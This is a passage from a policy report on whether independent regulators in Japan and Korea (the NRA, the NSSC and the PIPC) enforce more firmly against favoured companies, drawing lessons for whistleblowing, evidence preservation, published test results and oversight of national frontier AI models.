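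An engineer who reports a model's dangers has little protection if the company has not broken the law or lied to anyone, however serious the dangers are. The safety institute's planned website for public reports would not give employees permission to submit confidential test results.

A Japanese engineer is worse off as long as the AI Promotion Act carries no penalties. General labour law forbids unreasonable dismissal, and the whistleblower law might apply if the danger also involved a breach of another statute, such as a product safety law that covered a robot running METI's model. A letter to the AI Safety Institute would probably not count as a report to an authority, because the institute has no power to act on it. In Taiwan, an engineer at a private developer would have to rely on any protection in labour law or industry-specific rules.

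Engineers in all three countries could write to a regulator abroad, as Kim Gwang-ho did. The European Union's AI Office, for example, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. An official there would have no stake in a Korean or Japanese national champion. But Korean law lifts the duty of confidentiality for reports to recipients that the law names, and Korean courts punish people severely for sending important technology out of the country. An engineer who sent test records to Brussels might have to persuade a judge that the records contained evidence of a danger and not industrial secrets.

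## Does a separate regulator enforce more firmly?

An engineer's report changes little if the officials who receive it want the product to succeed. Japan and Korea have moved some enforcement to commissions outside the ministry that promotes the industry. Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) after the Fukushima accident. Korea set up the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), and later gave its Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) the power to punish companies. All three regulators have imposed heavy losses on companies their governments supported, but they have often depended on outsiders to alert them to problems.

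| | NRA (Japan) | NSSC (Korea) | PIPC (Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2012 | 2011 | 2011, with its own enforcement powers since 2020 |
| Place in government | Attached to the environment ministry | Under the president, then under the prime minister since 2013 | Under the prime minister |
| Members | 5, for five years | 9, for three years | 9, for three years |
| Who chooses them | Prime minister, with the consent of both houses of the Diet | President, with four nominated by the National Assembly | President, with five nominated by political parties |
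| Money | State budget, partly from a tax on electricity | State budget and charges on nuclear companies | State budget |

An unusual extra safeguard bars NRA staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, because an official who expects to go back to METI has a reason not to annoy it. The law allowed exceptions for the first five years, and it does not restrict moves from those ministries to the NRA. In 2022 former METI officials held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat.

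### Reactors that the NRA stopped

In July 2013 the NRA introduced standards that required companies to prepare their plants for severe accidents, long blackouts, and larger earthquakes and tsunamis. The standards apply to old reactors as well as new ones, so companies had to upgrade their idle reactors before restarting them.

The NRA has also stopped a reactor that was running well. Each plant had to build a backup control facility in case of a terrorist attack, and in 2019 several companies said they would miss the deadline. The NRA refused to extend it, so Kyushu Electric had to shut down its Sendai 1 reactor for eight months from March 2020. NISA, which had let TEPCO miss its deadline for a tsunami review, would probably have let the reactor keep running.

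A harder test involved TEPCO itself. A state-backed fund has held just over half of the votes in the company since 2012, and TEPCO needs profits from its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to help pay for the Fukushima disaster. In April 2021 the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, which made a restart impossible. Intruder alarms had been out of order for long periods, and an employee had entered the control room with a colleague's pass. The ban lasted until December 2023, although Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had said in August 2022 that he wanted the plant running again. The ban may have hurt TEPCO less than it seems, because the local governor had not agreed to a restart either. The NRA was also slow to act. Its staff knew about the misused pass in September 2020 but did not tell the commissioners until January 2021.

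In November 2024 the NRA rejected a reactor under the 2013 standards for the first time. Japan Atomic Power, which belongs mainly to the large power companies, wanted to restart Tsuruga 2. The standards do not allow a reactor above an active fault, meaning one that may have moved in roughly the past 120,000 years. In 2020 the NRA's reviewers noticed that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples, in some places changing "unsolidified" to "solidified". They suspended the review twice. In the end the NRA concluded that the company had not ruled out an active fault beneath the reactor.

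The company had to show that the fault was not active, so the NRA did not need to prove that it was. An AI law could put the same burden on developers, so that missing or unreliable test results would count against a release. But the Tsuruga decision was easier than stopping a working reactor, because the plant had been idle since 2011.

### Too strict or too lenient?

Power companies and many politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party think the NRA is far too slow. It was supposed to finish each review in about two years, but Hokkaido Electric waited twelve years for approval of its Tomari 3 reactor. By the end of 2025 only 14 reactors had restarted, and companies had spent more than 5 trillion yen on safety measures.

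Delay can also cause deaths. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdowns led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died as a result than from the accident. The NRA was not to blame for most of this, because nearly all the reactors were idle before it opened. Companies that submitted poor evidence also caused some of the later delays. But a regulator with no stake in an industry may care too little about the harm its caution does, as the one in the worked example did when it issued orders that cost more than they saved.

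Other critics think the NRA is too lenient on old reactors. After Fukushima, the Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20. In 2022 the government decided to stop counting some of reactors' idle time toward the limit. The NRA considered the length of operation a matter of energy policy, and in February 2023 it voted four to one for a new inspection system that accommodated the change. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against the system because no new scientific finding had prompted it. A citizens' group had already revealed that NRA staff had privately discussed the change with METI officials before the commissioners took it up.

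METI's minister now decides how long a reactor may operate, although the NRA must still approve its condition. The government gave METI this decision by changing the law, so it never had to overrule the NRA. A later government could weaken an independent AI safety institute in the same way, by moving its hardest decisions back to the ministry that promotes AI.

### Forged certificates in Korea

In October 2011, Korea moved nuclear safety regulation from its science ministry, which also promoted nuclear research, to the new Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC). The NSSC soon missed a serious incident. In February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance, and its managers hid this for a month. The incident came to light after a Busan city councillor overheard people discussing it in a restaurant.

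That November, the industry ministry announced that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Two reactors were shut down while workers replaced the parts. An outsider had tipped off the reactors' operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), a subsidiary of the state-controlled Korea Electric Power.

In April 2013 the NSSC learned of a worse case through an anonymous tip to its own reporting line. A testing company had falsified results for control cables, which must keep working during an accident so that safety systems can cool the reactor. On 28 May the NSSC ordered two running reactors to shut down and kept a third offline. They stayed shut until January 2014, through a summer of power shortages. The NSSC had itself licensed the two running reactors in December 2011, so the order meant admitting a mistake. By October prosecutors had charged 100 people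 over the forgeries, including a former head of KHNP.

This may be the best example of credible enforcement in either country's nuclear industry. The NSSC publicly imposed a heavy loss on a state-owned company before any accident, while the country needed the electricity, and nobody reversed the order.

The NSSC did this two months after President Park Geun-hye's government, in March 2013, moved it from the president's office to the prime minister's and lowered its chair from ministerial to vice-ministerial rank. It evidently did not need high rank to act, though rank might matter more in a budget or staffing dispute that the public never hears about.

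Having a separate regulator did little to improve detection. The forged documents deceived both the old regulator and the new one until informants exposed them. The NSSC's reporting line may have encouraged the second informant, but the first had gone to the company.

### SK Telecom's breach and its two investigators

The closest test involving a current AI champion is the data breach at SK Telecom, one of the three companies left in MSIT's contest to build a national AI model. In April 2025 hackers took information on more than 23 million of its users. *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that the hackers had first entered the company's network in August 2021. SK Telecom had missed a chance to stop them in 2022, left a security flaw unrepaired since 2016, and stored more than 26 million authentication keys without encryption. Criminals can use these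 keys to copy a customer's SIM card, which identifies a phone to the network.

MSIT and the PIPC investigated SK Telecom separately. MSIT was firm, though one might have expected leniency from a ministry that oversees telecoms companies and was about to choose its AI contestants. In May it told the company to stop signing up new customers until it had enough replacement SIM cards, and the company did so for about seven weeks. The ministry inspected all 42,605 of the company's servers and found 28 infected, according to a Yonhap report carried by LatestLY.

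On 4 July the ministry announced that SK Telecom was at fault and must let customers leave without paying exit fees. If the company refused, the ministry could issue corrective orders or cancel its registration, Asia Business Daily reported. SK Telecom agreed within hours. It promised customers a package worth 500 billion won, including the fee waiver, and promised to spend a further 700 billion won on security over five years, according to The Korea Times (2025). The ministry also planned to refer the company for criminal investigation for violating an order to preserve evidence, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025).

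On 4 August the ministry chose SK Telecom as one of the five teams for the national AI model. On 27 August the PIPC fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $97 million), the commission's largest fine until then. It also ordered SK Telecom to give its privacy chief authority over all its processing of personal data. The commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said two of the nine commissioners had withdrawn from the case because their participation might have seemed unfair (Asia Business Daily, *Personal Information Commission Holds Plenary Session on the 27th*, 2025).

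MSIT's own fine, for reporting the breach late, could not exceed 30 million won. But this difference comes from the laws the two bodies enforce and is weak evidence of their willingness to punish. Privacy law allowed a fine of up to 3% of related revenue, and SK Telecom's came to about 1.4%, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] KT 과징금 부과율 0.9%…'매우 중대한 위반' 피했다*. In February 2026, the National Assembly passed an amendment raising the limit to 10% of revenue for serious or repeated breaches, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). If lawmakers made the AI safety institute independent but left the AI Basic Act's fines unchanged, developers would still have little to fear from them.

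The fine was substantial, at about 7% of SK Telecom's operating profit for 2024, but the ministry's sales ban and fee waiver may well have cost the company more. This counts against the idea that only a separate regulator will act against a favoured company.

But MSIT had advantages that it would lack in an AI case. SK Telecom served about half the population, so the public was angry and a lenient minister would have looked bad. Telecoms law let the ministry cancel the company's registration, while the AI Basic Act provides no registration to cancel. Customers could switch to SK Telecom's rivals, KT and LG Uplus, so firm enforcement did not endanger the country's phone service. The frontier AI project will have a single recipient, with no other company to fall back on.

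Neither body delayed an AI product. SK Telecom kept its place in the contest, so the ministry could punish the phone company without holding up the national model. The fine came four years after the hackers first broke in.

### Will the fine survive?

On 19 January 2026, one day before the deadline, SK Telecom asked the Seoul Administrative Court to cancel the fine, DigitalToday reported. The company considers the fine excessive compared with similar cases, such as the 69.2 billion won Google paid in 2022 for using personal data without consent. SK Telecom also points out that customers lost no money and that it has put 1.2 trillion won into compensation and security. Ko's successor, Song Kyung-hee, replied that such fines are meant to hold companies responsible for poor management, whether or not anyone lost money (Lee, 2026, *Korea privacy chief vows to fight SK Telecom suit*).

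The case is at an early stage. *KT, 펨토셀 과징금 행정소송 본격 검토...개인정보위 의결서 수령* (박, 2026) reports that the court held its first hearing in September 2026. The article also explains that a lawsuit is little evidence of whether a fine is fair, because shareholders may accuse directors of neglecting their duty if they accept a large fine without challenging it.

Another ruling suggests that a court could uphold the PIPC's findings but still cancel its fine. In July 2026 the Seoul High Court agreed with the Fair Trade Commission that SK Telecom had exaggerated its 5G speeds, but cancelled the entire 16.8 billion won fine. The commission had treated the advertising as continuous, although the company had taken the material down for about ten months, according to 서 (2026), in *SK텔레콤, '5G 속도 과장광고' 소송 일부 승소…168억 과징금 취소*. The commission can recalculate the fine, but it imposed the original in 2023. A regulator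 therefore needs good lawyers and accountants as well as independence.

### Evidence that companies destroy

The PIPC's next large case showed how much a separate regulator still depends on the companies it investigates. Criminals had used credentials copied from KT's femtocells, small base stations that improve reception in homes and offices, to enter the company's network and make fraudulent mobile payments. In July 2026 the commission fined KT 54 billion won.

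The commission could not determine what hackers had taken from 38 other KT servers infected with malicious software. KT had known about the infections since March 2024 but had not reported them. When officials began to check telecoms companies after the SK Telecom breach, KT deleted the logs of ten servers, according to PIPC (2026). It then told the commission that it had no data about the infected servers. A hacking magazine revealed a suspected leak at LG Uplus, but the company had reinstalled or scrapped servers before the commission began investigating.

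The PIPC could ask for evidence but had no power to search for it. It referred both companies to criminal investigators, and it wants new powers to order companies to preserve evidence and to punish them for destroying it before an investigation starts. An official said in 안 (2026), in *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억⋯"매출 산정·유출 규모 달라" [일문일답]* that these powers will not apply to past conduct. MSIT could already order SK Telecom to preserve evidence, so in this respect the promoting ministry was better equipped than the separate regulator.

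Still, the PIPC found a leak that the ministry's team had missed. The ministry had confirmed the infections at KT but announced no further leak of personal data. The PIPC kept looking and found that hackers had stolen information about some of KT's employees and business partners. It also recovered traces of the deleted logs. But it had more time than the ministry's team, so these findings do not prove that it was more willing to look.

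An AI developer could delete a bad test result even more easily than KT deleted its logs. It would help to require developers to keep records of every safety test from the start, with a heavy penalty for deletion, and to let the regulator collect those records without the company's cooperation.

### Who chooses the commissioners?

A government can weaken a commission by appointing sympathetic members, but it cannot always predict what they will do. In 2014 Japan's government replaced two of the NRA's first commissioners, including a seismologist whom power companies considered too strict. One replacement, Satoru Tanaka, had recently been a director of the nuclear industry's main association. The previous government's guidelines would have excluded him, but the new government set them aside. The other, Ishiwatari, later led the review that rejected Tsuruga 2 and cast the only vote against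 the change to reactor lifetimes.

Korea's privacy commission offers similar evidence. The previous president appointed Ko, who chaired it when it fined SK Telecom. The current president chose Song, a former senior official at MSIT. Under her, the commission has fined KT and the American-listed retailer Coupang, whose 625 billion won penalty in June 2026 was a record. So far, her background has not made the commission visibly more lenient.

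The NSSC gives more reason for concern, because its two decisions on the ageing Wolsong 1 reactor both matched the policy of the government of the day. It let the reactor run for longer in 2015, under a president who supported nuclear power, then approved its permanent closure in 2019, under a president who wanted to phase nuclear power out. KHNP had applied for both decisions, so the NSSC may only have judged each application on its merits.

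Expertise is so scarce that separate regulators also have trouble finding members and advisers with no ties to industry. Companies also value regulators' former members. The PIPC's first chair now advises the law firm that represented KT before the commission, and people in the industry suspect that KT hired the firm for this connection, according to *KT 과징금에서 존재감 확인한 ‘전관’…로펌 세종, 개보위 소송 ‘다크호스’ 부상* (고, 2026). The commission has a plausible explanation for KT's smaller fine that doesn't involve favouritism. KT's confirmed leak affected 16,647 people, compared with 23 million at SK Telecom, and did not include authentication keys.

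An AI regulator would have an even smaller pool to choose from, and a ban on working for developers afterwards would deter some candidates. A shorter ban, with members paid while it lasts, and a rule that members must withdraw from cases involving recent employers would deter fewer.

### Would other remedies work better?

A duty to publish test results can change behaviour even if the regulator does nothing more. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a rule that made larger American water companies mail their customers an annual report on water quality. The rule cut these companies' violations in Massachusetts by roughly 30–44%. Water companies had to run standard tests, whereas an AI developer might avoid embarrassment by testing less. The law would therefore have to specify which tests a developer must run and which results it must publish.

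Courts open to residents can stop a project that both the company and the regulator want. In March 2016, a court in Otsu, Japan, ordered Kansai Electric to shut down its running Takahama 3 reactor, which the NRA had approved. The company obeyed the next day, but a higher court lifted the order a year later. In 2017, after more than 2,000 people sued, a Seoul court cancelled the NSSC's extension for Wolsong 1, partly because two commissioners had worked too recently on nuclear companies' projects. The reactor could keep running during the appeal. Like the farmers at Houli, residents can expose a bad decision more easily than they can stop its effects.

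Claims for damages may deter companies more than fines do. A Korean consumer panel proposed that SK Telecom pay 100,000 won to each applicant. If every affected customer received that much, the total would be about 2.3 trillion won, or 17 times the PIPC's fine. SK Telecom did not have to accept the proposal, and about 9,000 subscribers have sued it separately, according to Financial News' *Was My USIM Data Also Hacked?* (2026). But a patient harmed in an attack on a hospital would have as much trouble proving what caused the harm as Samsung's sick workers did.

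Foreign regulators are useful because they have little reason to protect another country's champion. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators followed. The American regulator, which had certified the aircraft, was among the last to act. Similarly, the American road safety regulator punished Hyundai far more heavily over its engines than Korea did. But foreign regulators have power only over products that reach their markets, and an AI model built mainly for Korean users might never be released abroad. Foreign regulators may also be harsh for commercial reasons, which gives the home government an excuse to ignore them.

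Evaluators from another country would be less exposed to pressure from MSIT or METI, but they can see only what their hosts show them. In 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident, a team of foreign experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed nuclear regulation in Japan and judged NISA to be independent in practice from the officials who promoted nuclear power. Testing an AI model directly should be more reliable than interviewing its regulators, provided the evaluators get full access and are allowed to publish what they find.

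Kim Myung-joo, who directs Korea's AI Safety Institute, hopes Korea could one day evaluate American and Chinese models for countries that do not trust each other, but admits that it still lacks the skills, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. Korea could start by inviting foreign institutes to test its own frontier model, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate. Kim considers it the most advanced in testing frontier models, and told British officials in August 2026 that Korea would actively join tests shared among national institutes. Governments may not want foreign officials to examine a model they consider a strategic asset, so the investment contract should settle the terms of access before the model exists.

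Publishing test results would probably add the most for the least money, because the other remedies depend on it. Residents need the results to persuade a judge, and a foreign regulator needs them to know that it should investigate. But none of these remedies would let anyone order a developer to hold back a model on the day a test reveals a danger. That still takes a domestic regulator with the legal power to stop a release, and the NSSC's order of May 2013 shows that a Korean regulator can use such a power against a state-owned company.
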